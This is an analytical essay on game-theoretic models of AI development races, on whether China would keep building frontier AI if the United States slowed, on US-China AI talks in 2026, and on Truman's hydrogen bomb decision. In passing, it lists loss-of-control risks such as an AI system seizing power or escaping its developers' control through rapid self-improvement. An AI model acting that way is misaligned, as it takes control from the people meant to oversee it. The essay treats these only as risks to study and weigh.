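*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that much of the later work starts from. Teams choose how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each unit of care reduces their speed by one unit. The team with the highest capability minus care builds the first AI. That AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's level of care, so a winning team that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

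The teams also feel some degree of enmity, which is in effect how bad they think a rival's win would be, as a fraction of how bad a disaster would be. A team with an enmity of 1 considers the two equally bad.

Suppose two such teams have capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own or the other's. Under the formula that Armstrong and colleagues derive, each team chooses a care level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose maximum care and there is no risk.

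More surprisingly, information can raise the risk of disaster. If the two bitter rivals learn their capabilities, the chance rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that sees a competitor just behind it will cut corners to stay in front. A weak team has no special reason to gamble until it finds out that it is weak.

Extra teams usually add to the danger too. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than taking risks. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

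These results explain how people who all want to be careful can end up careless. They are less useful for deciding whether anyone should stop, because they rest on the assumption that a team can only choose how many precautions to take.

### A leader that pauses while the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the choice of how much care to take with a choice between racing and pausing, and allows the two states to be unequal. The model's variables are the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, the winner's advantage, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, and technological uncertainty. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and none if it paused. Unlike in the example above, a state that pauses can still beat one that races, especially if it starts well ahead.

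Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four "worlds".

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |

According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, two equal states in a winner-take-all contest with low uncertainty will both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Both pause if the harm is more than 8.9 times that value, and the outcome depends on trust in between. This middle range is much wider than in the invented example, mainly because a state that pauses while its rival races gives up a fair chance of winning and still faces the risk the rival creates.

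Subversion, in which the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, requires a gap between the states. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins safely 62 per cent of the time, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the frontrunner does better to pause and the laggard does better to race.

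A large lead gives a state room to be careful, and the state behind gains most from gambling. This is almost the opposite of the usual argument about an American slowdown, which is that America can't pause because China would catch up. If America is well ahead, China would need stronger persuasion to pause, and an American pause might still be sensible even if China kept going. This reasoning doesn't apply if the two are nearly level.

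A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier to sustain, as in the invented example. For two equal states, reducing the advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a stable joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling technological uncertainty lowers the threshold by about as much. Roussel and colleagues describe this variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one of the two states always builds it, so the variable measures how much luck, rather than capability, decides who wins. The result therefore gives little reason to think that doubts about whether superintelligence is possible would make a pause easier to sustain.

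The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That affiliation is a reason to check the paper's input numbers carefully, but not to distrust its algebra, which anyone can check.

The most important of those is the 15 per cent, an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In the largest, of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but typical estimates for extinction itself were around 5 per cent. Respondents were also estimating how likely a catastrophe is, while the model depends on how much likelier racing makes it. Racing adds much less than 15 points if AI would be nearly as dangerous after a pause, and more if hurried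 development is far more dangerous than the average respondent had in mind.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that the world is moving towards a stable pause, because people increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be very harmful. They cite open letters, polls and the creation of AI safety institutes since 2023, which are decent evidence that concern has grown. However, their thresholds depend on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the value of winning, and governments have also come to expect more from winning. If both rise together, states may be no closer to pausing.

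### Changing the payoffs

The most direct argument against racing starts from its supporters' own beliefs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally and put survival first. They argue that if both are true, a race would raise the risk of war between great powers, loss of control and the undermining of liberal democracy. War becomes more likely because a rival that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to attack before the race is over. The paper concludes that the states are in a trust dilemma.

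Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by changing the prisoner's dilemma table in three steps.

They first lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in at least five ways: a system might seize power, a person might use one to dominate everyone else, a state might start a preventive war, a series of disruptions might bring down society, or people might gradually hand control to AI without meaning to. Solving alignment (getting AI systems to act as their designers or users intend) directly addresses only the first. Even if each had only a 5 per cent chance of happening, independent of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent.

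Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing AI would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that researchers learn from better models, but argue that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one arrives. They add that testing is useful mainly if someone can act on the results, so learning that a system is unsafe helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

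Next, they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not dominate anyone. To dominate a rival, a state might need AI that is many generations ahead. They doubt that companies can yet keep out the most capable state hackers, so the rival could steal the model. It could also sabotage the data centres. Very rapid improvement in AI might produce a big enough lead, but it would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

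Finally, they raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate can share safety research and reduce the risk of war. This produces the trust dilemma table shown earlier.

The last step is the weakest. After the first two changes, racing alone and joint restraint are both worth 3, so the trust dilemma depends on the two points added for cooperation. A critic who thinks a deal between Washington and Beijing would be hollow won't accept those points. The numbers also only rank the outcomes, so we can't use them to work out how much trust a state would need.

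In the final table, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, scoring 1 against 0 for pausing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what. They say that no state can be certain of this, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They mention in a footnote that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, the score for racing could fall below 0, and pausing would be better even against a rival that is certain to race.

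Abraham, Kavner and Moon try to stay neutral in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025). They model two identical countries that simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up at the expense of safety. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, countries are more likely to speed up. When the risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. This second case is close to a trust dilemma, despite the paper's title. Root likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) that adding cumulative risks to the game could make cooperation possible.

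Governments can change the payoffs as well as estimate them. In the invented example, suppose a state that raced while the other paused faced sanctions that lowered its payoff by 0.2. Racing against a pausing rival would then be the better choice only if C were below 1, instead of below 2.33. A modest penalty could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, provided the other side could detect the racing and was willing to punish it.

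### Pacing, and what rivals can see

In most of these models, each side chooses once, at the same time, although Abraham and colleagues also study repeated decisions. Real developers can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can do this and examines when companies that care only about profit would pace frontier AI development without a government making them. Fudenberg and Koh wrote it after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for such pacing in September 2026.

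Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed between these two. There is no risk as long as the most capable AI stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. The risk generally grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research. A company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

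In this setting, pacing means advancing together at the speed of safety research. If one company starts ahead, it waits for the other to catch up before advancing.

The outcome depends on the disaster rate, which Fudenberg and Koh sum up in a single figure for a race that begins at the edge of what is safe. In one of their examples, safety research moves at half the top speed and a company's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's does. The figure then has two cut-offs, at 0.5 and 1.

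- Below 0.5, the companies race. Racing together earns them enough extra profit to outweigh the risk, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely.
- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies would earn more by pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not. A company would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never did.

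The middle range is a trust dilemma over time. When Fudenberg and Koh set the disaster rate at 0.9, a leader that slowed down while its rival kept racing earned about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make a purely self-interested company refuse to slow down. But the companies in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, so a company that cared even a little about the rest of the world might accept the loss.

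Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. But if AI is already far ahead of safety research, a leader following the pacing strategy will race anyway, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger. Companies that plan to pace themselves later may therefore wait too long.

Fudenberg and Koh then let companies hide their progress. Each company releases a new model a fixed time after finishing it, and its rival can't see the model until then. If safety research moves at half the top speed, a company that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. Its rival can then start racing but can't undo the lead. A longer delay makes cheating more tempting.

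So if the disaster rate is low, companies won't pace, however open they are. If it is in the middle range, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, and if it is high enough, they can pace even with long delays. Outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay by reporting what its unreleased models can do. Two states trying to verify an agreement would face the same problem.

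This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to each other. Learning that a rival is close behind can then only encourage a team to cut corners. When companies can react, each knows that if it cheats, the other will see and start to race, which gives both a reason not to cheat. Openness about capabilities is therefore more useful when developers have already agreed, at least tacitly, what they will do if one of them speeds up.

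### What the models assume away

In nearly all of these models, each state or company is a single actor with one goal. Roussel and colleagues admit that real states contain many people with their own goals and strategies. An American president has to think about the next election, and might gain more from announcing a breakthrough this year than from avoiding a disaster that could happen under a successor. A lobbyist for an AI company may worry more about losing to another American company than to a Chinese one. Politics can also encourage caution if voters punish recklessness. But leaders may have little to gain from ordering a pause that would serve the national interest.

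The models mostly have two players, and adding more increases the temptation to break a pause. In the invented example, a state that pauses alongside one equal rival has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but only a 20 per cent chance if it pauses alongside four, so it has more to gain by racing ahead. The harm from a catastrophe needed to remove that temptation rises from 2.33 to 4.33.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much gloomier than most of the game theorists. He argues that racing is the best choice for each AI developer whatever the others do, and that coordination is harder over AI than it was over nuclear weapons. His recent evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about limiting such weapons. This is an unreviewed working paper, written with help from AI,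 and the comparison is a poor one because Russia and Ukraine were already at war and a drone doesn't threaten to destroy the country that launches it.

More players don't always make racing more attractive, either. In the invented example, a state that joins one other racer has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. A state that joins four has only a 20 per cent chance, and still adds its own 15 per cent risk to theirs. It should join one racer if C is below 2.83 but four only if C is below 1.13, so racing is most tempting when there are few or no other racers.

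Another common assumption is that pausing makes AI completely safe. Suppose instead that a joint pause leaves a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe when someone eventually builds superintelligence. Pausing together is then less attractive, and racing against a rival that pauses is the better choice until C reaches 3.75. The threshold for racing against a rival that races is still 2.83. If C is between the two, each state wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so news that others will go ahead is a reason to hold back.

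In these models, both sides also usually share the same view of the risk. Abraham and colleagues assume this explicitly, and Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as a fact that both states act on. But experts' estimates of the risk differ by large factors, and there is no reason to expect Washington and Beijing to agree.

Suppose that C is 4 for both equal states in the invented example, but one believes that each racer adds a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and the other believes that each adds 5 per cent. The worried state will pause and the optimistic state will race, whatever the other does. The optimistic state wins unless there is a catastrophe, and the worried state faces a risk it would not have chosen. More trust wouldn't help, because neither state is mistaken about what the other will do. The worried state would do better to show its rival the evidence that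 racing is dangerous, even if that meant revealing some of what it knew about AI.

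## Would others go ahead? The United States, China and the race

When Americans say that others will build frontier AI if the United States doesn't, they mean China. Whether they are right is a factual question that game theory can't settle.

The claim that America can't safely slow down rests on three beliefs: that China is close behind and trying to build the same thing, that it would keep going at the same speed if American companies slowed, and that whoever came second would lose something it could never get back. Each belief could be true without the others, although calling the contest a race makes all three sound obvious. For example, China might be close behind mainly because it copies American work, in which case it might slow down if American companies did. Or China might overtake the United States without doing it lasting harm.

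### The case for racing

In its 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration said that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Arbel and Tokson (2026) disagree in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, but they quote several politicians who share this view. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if America pauses to work on safety, its people could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (AI controlled by the People's Republic of China). Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, shares the worry and thinks that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

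Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, makes a more modest argument. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported his view that American companies need to stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. This argument doesn't require anyone to win the race permanently, because defenders benefit from every extra month in which their AI is better than the attackers'.

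The most ambitious argument is that a lead could be decisive. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release in 2022: AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. In 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic used this kind of reasoning to argue that a group of allied countries should scale up AI quickly while keeping the most important chips from their rivals, then offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became democracies.

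A small lead could become a decisive one. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its AI becomes able to speed up AI research tenfold. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as would previously have taken five years. By the time its rival gets the same speed-up, the leader may have weapons and hacking tools years beyond anything the rival can defend against. If the leader uses them to shut down the rival's data centres, the rival never catches up.

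President Trump has resisted slowing down for reasons that don't depend on this theory. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Some of his advisers don't believe AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, has called the idea a distraction. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". If so, a country that loses the race loses sales and influence, which is bad but recoverable.

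### What China is aiming for

Transformer points out that Beijing's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, partly to boost the economy and partly to cope with demographic problems. China's latest five-year plan, released in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that wording doesn't suggest a crash programme. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also hasn't tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state-led AGI project would need.

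Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree more about how to build AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), thinks true AGI would need a body that can act on the physical world, so he wouldn't expect bigger language models alone to achieve it.

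This is decent evidence that Beijing isn't running a secret version of the Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence about what China will end up building. A model that is good enough to run a factory, write its software and answer its customers is a long way towards AGI, even if planners don't call it that. American companies reached the frontier without a government plan for AGI, and Chinese companies could do the same.

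China's plans can also change. Its government has cared about its position in AI since at least 2017, when the State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to take AGI seriously, and seeing an American company pull far ahead might well have that effect.

### How far behind China is

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach.

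The four months between the releases are a poor measure of how far behind China is now, because R1 came out in January 2025 and was one model using one technique. Release dates also don't show how long each company had a working version before releasing it. Chris McGuire, a former official on America's National Security Council, gave a vaguer but more recent estimate after the two countries' leaders met in September 2026. He said that the United States still had an advantage but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. That advantage would surprise many Americans, since three times as many told Pew that China was ahead as said the United States was.

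China is much further behind in making chips. Bessent said in November that it was "probably many years behind" in building its own. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, which is second-tier by Nvidia's standards, and they have ordered few of them. A country can be years behind in chips but only months behind in models if its developers use their chips more efficiently, borrow other people's methods or rent better machines abroad.

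The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would be rented from overseas data centres and another 7 per cent would come from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reported these estimates after the American government moved against both sources in November. If the new rules worked perfectly and China could not replace what it lost, it would have about 60 per cent of the forecast computing power, and a project that used a fixed share of the total would take about two-thirds longer.

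The real effect will be smaller, because no export control works perfectly and China is building its own chips as fast as it can. It also depends on whether Washington keeps the controls strict. The same month, Trump lobbied Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive and is one of the best-known American supporters of selling advanced chips to China. The gap between the two countries therefore depends partly on American policy, and it could shrink or grow within a couple of years even without new research ideas in either country.

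### If American companies slowed down

Whether China would keep developing AI as quickly depends on where its speed comes from. Arbel and Tokson argue that much of it comes from the United States, because knowledge about AI leaks easily.

Companies share some of their AI advances deliberately. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models for anyone to build on, and DeepSeek used them to make smaller versions of R1.

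Some of a model's capability leaks through distillation, in which another developer trains a weaker model to imitate the stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such good answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax did this to its models, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of similar campaigns in a White House memo, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

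A company can reveal something valuable to its competitors by releasing a model, even if it keeps its methods secret. Before OpenAI released o1, researchers suspected that letting a model think for longer would give it new abilities, but nobody outside the company knew whether this would work at scale. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, but the release showed other developers that the approach was worth pursuing, and they moved their researchers on to it.

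If American companies slowed down unilaterally, Chinese companies would probably keep catching up at about their present speed at first, because they would still have better models to copy. Once they had caught up, they would have no better models to distil from and nobody to show them which ideas work. They would have to try their own ideas, and some would fail. So America would probably lose much of its lead, and then China would slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

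Chinese companies are capable of original work. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how the company had built it. Arbel and Tokson think o1 helped Chinese developers innovate by showing that better algorithms could matter as much as more chips. If so, losing a leader to follow would slow China less than it would slow a mere imitator.

The same leakiness creates a problem for people who want America to speed up. If Chinese companies learn from whatever American companies do, then American acceleration speeds them up too. America's lead may not grow, and both countries would reach dangerous AI sooner.

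China's willingness to carry on might also depend on what America does. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each side arms for its own protection, the other takes this as a threat, and both end up less safe. There is a little evidence of this with AI. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but we would expect it if talk of a race strengthens the people on each side who most want one.

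Chinese state media and commentators say that American controls will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, as Asia Times (2026) reported. They have a motive for saying so, since they want the controls lifted, but Trump says something similar. In November he said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. The drawback, he told reporters, was that "China makes chips too" and without American ones "they'll make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

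This is the "others will" argument applied to chips. The small number of H200 orders suggests that Trump is right about what China is trying to do. But if Bessent is right that China is years behind, Chinese chips can't yet fully replace American ones, and refusing to sell would slow Chinese developers for some time.

### What coming second would cost

The race to the moon ended when someone got there, but Arbel and Tokson can't find an equivalent endpoint for AI. In past arms races, a new weapon gave one side a temporary advantage, then spread to every country that could afford to build it. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI will spread faster, so a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it gives up. Politicians who mean this when they talk about winning should say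 so.

It would also be extremely dangerous to try. Many of China's nuclear weapons aren't connected to networks that an AI could hack, so even a country with much better AI might not be able to stop China from retaliating. China might also strike first, the danger Katzke and Futerman warned of.

The commercial case for a decisive lead is weaker still. Social networks are hard to overtake because people want to be where their friends are, but AI models mostly lack this network effect. A business can switch models when a cheaper or better one appears, and the companies at the top of the rankings keep changing places. Arbel and Tokson admit that there are good arguments on both sides about whether a company could eventually build a lasting advantage.

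Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which is used to make the most advanced chips. Leaders in both have stayed ahead because the work takes specialised factories, enormous investment and skills that people can't learn from a paper. Since frontier AI runs on those chips, a country that fell behind in making them could stay behind for a long time. That is a good reason to worry about losing a lead in chips, but not evidence that a few months' lead in models is worth much.

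The best argument that second place could be permanent is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself. Arbel and Tokson reply that this would give the AI's owner a lasting lead only if progress became exponential. They expect diminishing returns, as with most technologies, and shortages of hardware and electricity. In that case, rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

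I don't think this reply fully works, because the leader in the six-month example doesn't need exponential growth.

One country could permanently dominate its rival if it were far enough ahead, even for a short period, to do the rival permanent harm. But five things would have to go right for the leader. AI that improves itself would have to speed up progress a lot, the rival would have to fail to steal the model, the leader would have to keep control of its own AI and find a way past nuclear deterrence, and its government would have to be willing to attack or to threaten an attack convincingly. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance, all five would happen about 3 per cent of the time. They aren't really independent, since an AI good enough for the first might help with several of the others, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. Even 3 per cent would be a high risk of something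 as bad as permanent domination. However, the same rapid self-improvement would also make loss of control more likely, whichever country was ahead.

The case for racing also has an internal tension. If China can copy American advances within months, it is likely to reach any given level of AI, but being first is worth less. If advances are hard to copy, being first is worth more, but China is less likely to reach the same level if America slows down. Recursive self-improvement is so important to the case because it is one of the few ways a lead of a few months could be decisive.

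### Companies and the China argument

American technology companies have been warning about China for years, often when they wanted something from the government. Transformer bases its account of these warnings on a forthcoming paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, when California was considering a bill to make companies test their most powerful models for safety, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions to the Trump administration for the AI plan, and cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster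 and loosen copyright rules on training data.

Companies with opposite interests use the race with China to argue for conflicting policies, so they can't both be right about how to win it. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips so that China doesn't build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

None of this shows that the argument is false. A roofer who says your roof is leaking wants to be paid to fix it, but the roof may still be leaking, and you can check by looking at the ceiling. It makes sense to give the company's word less weight and look for evidence that doesn't depend on it.

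Some claims about China fail this test. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The claim that R1 was good does pass, because people could try the model themselves rather than trust an American lobbyist.

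Lobbying can mislead people even when every claim is true. A senator who hears about DeepSeek from 20 companies and about the AI+ Initiative from none will probably overestimate how much Beijing cares about AGI. The critics have interests too, and the two sides share some funding. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about a race to AGI.

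### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If the American and Chinese governments could agree to slow down together, what China would do alone would matter less. They have started to talk about AI, but not about a joint slowdown.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists this agreement seventh. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and Washington calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the different names don't indicate a disagreement about the goal.

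Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. An AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Bessent has suggested that the talks could also cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI.

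On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Less than a week later, the American government published rules to restrict China's remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. According to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, the rules put pressure on a trade truce that expires on 10 January, under which America was supposed to hold off on new technology curbs in return for a steady supply of Chinese minerals.

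Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said guardrails would be good, at least at a minimal level, but when a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't got into definitions (B.T., *Trump*, 2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", saying of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." He gave no details or dates.

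Bessent also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. China's own account was more cautious, with a general commitment to keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise Bessent described builds on a narrower one from 2024, when Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

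Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The summit may matter more to the two of them than to the other members. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the United States had removed much of the substance from the summit's agenda. The tariff cuts and the trade truce are still to be decided there, and the guardrails still lack specifics.

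Nothing the two governments have announced so far would make either slow down. McGuire thinks September's results may have been close to the most the relationship can bear. Still, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails and about two months later announced joint ones, which is a reason not to treat either government's position as fixed.

### Which belief has the best support

The best-supported belief is that China will keep building very capable AI and won't be far behind the United States. Its companies want to build it, its government wants AI in every industry, and both can learn from what the Americans do. China would likewise keep building and stay close even if nobody in its government cared about AGI.

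It is much less certain that China would keep going at the same speed if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers depend partly on American models, American discoveries and rented American chips, so they would probably catch up and then slow down, though nobody can yet estimate by how much.

The belief with the least support is that the country that came second could never recover. It depends on AI improving itself very quickly, and on the winning government being able and willing to use that advantage against a nuclear power. Yet the case for racing depends most on this belief, because a country that could recover from coming second would have far less reason to risk a catastrophe to come first.

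## Past cases in which states refrained or went ahead

Nobody can yet check whether China would keep building frontier AI if America slowed down. But American officials have predicted that rivals would go ahead with other technologies if America held back, and in some of those cases we know what the rivals did.

### The hydrogen bomb

On 23 September 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Less than two weeks later, Lewis Strauss urged an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". Strauss was one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. The commission expected the new weapon to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

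The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, but none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority effort to develop it. They did not oppose all nuclear weapons, since the same report called for more atomic weapons for use on the battlefield.

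They disagreed about what America should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super, and hoped this would set an example. In reply to the argument that the Russians might build it anyway, they wrote that an American programme wouldn't deter the Russians from trying, and that America could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs if the Russians ever used the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the president to condemn the weapon and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought a pledge could work even without inspectors, because American instruments would probably detect a test.

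The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) argued the opposite to the defence secretary in November. They wrote that a unilateral American decision not to develop the weapon "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere", and that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have it when America didn't. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) added that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds and that the Kremlin wouldn't believe an American promise.

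Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the Fermi-Rabi proposal in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*. He wrote that America had spent three years insisting on strict inspection of atomic weapons and would now be relying on "a mere paper pledge". He also asked what use it would be to detect a Soviet test if America was by then too far behind to catch up.

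The commission split three to two against going ahead, as its chairman reported to Truman (Lilienthal 1949, in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*). Henry Smyth, one of the three, pointed out that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to build at full speed. The two dissenters, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first and build the bomb if that failed.

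Truman decided in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950 to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described the meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" His advisers nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The same day, he announced that the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*).

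Truman asked what the Russians were able to do. He also needed to know whether they would do it if America held back, and how much worse off America would be if it waited to find out.

### What the Soviet records show

Truman's advisers were right that the Russians would go ahead. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the physicist German Goncharov used Soviet records to show that the Soviet government formally ordered work on a hydrogen bomb on 10 June 1948, nearly 20 months before Truman's decision.

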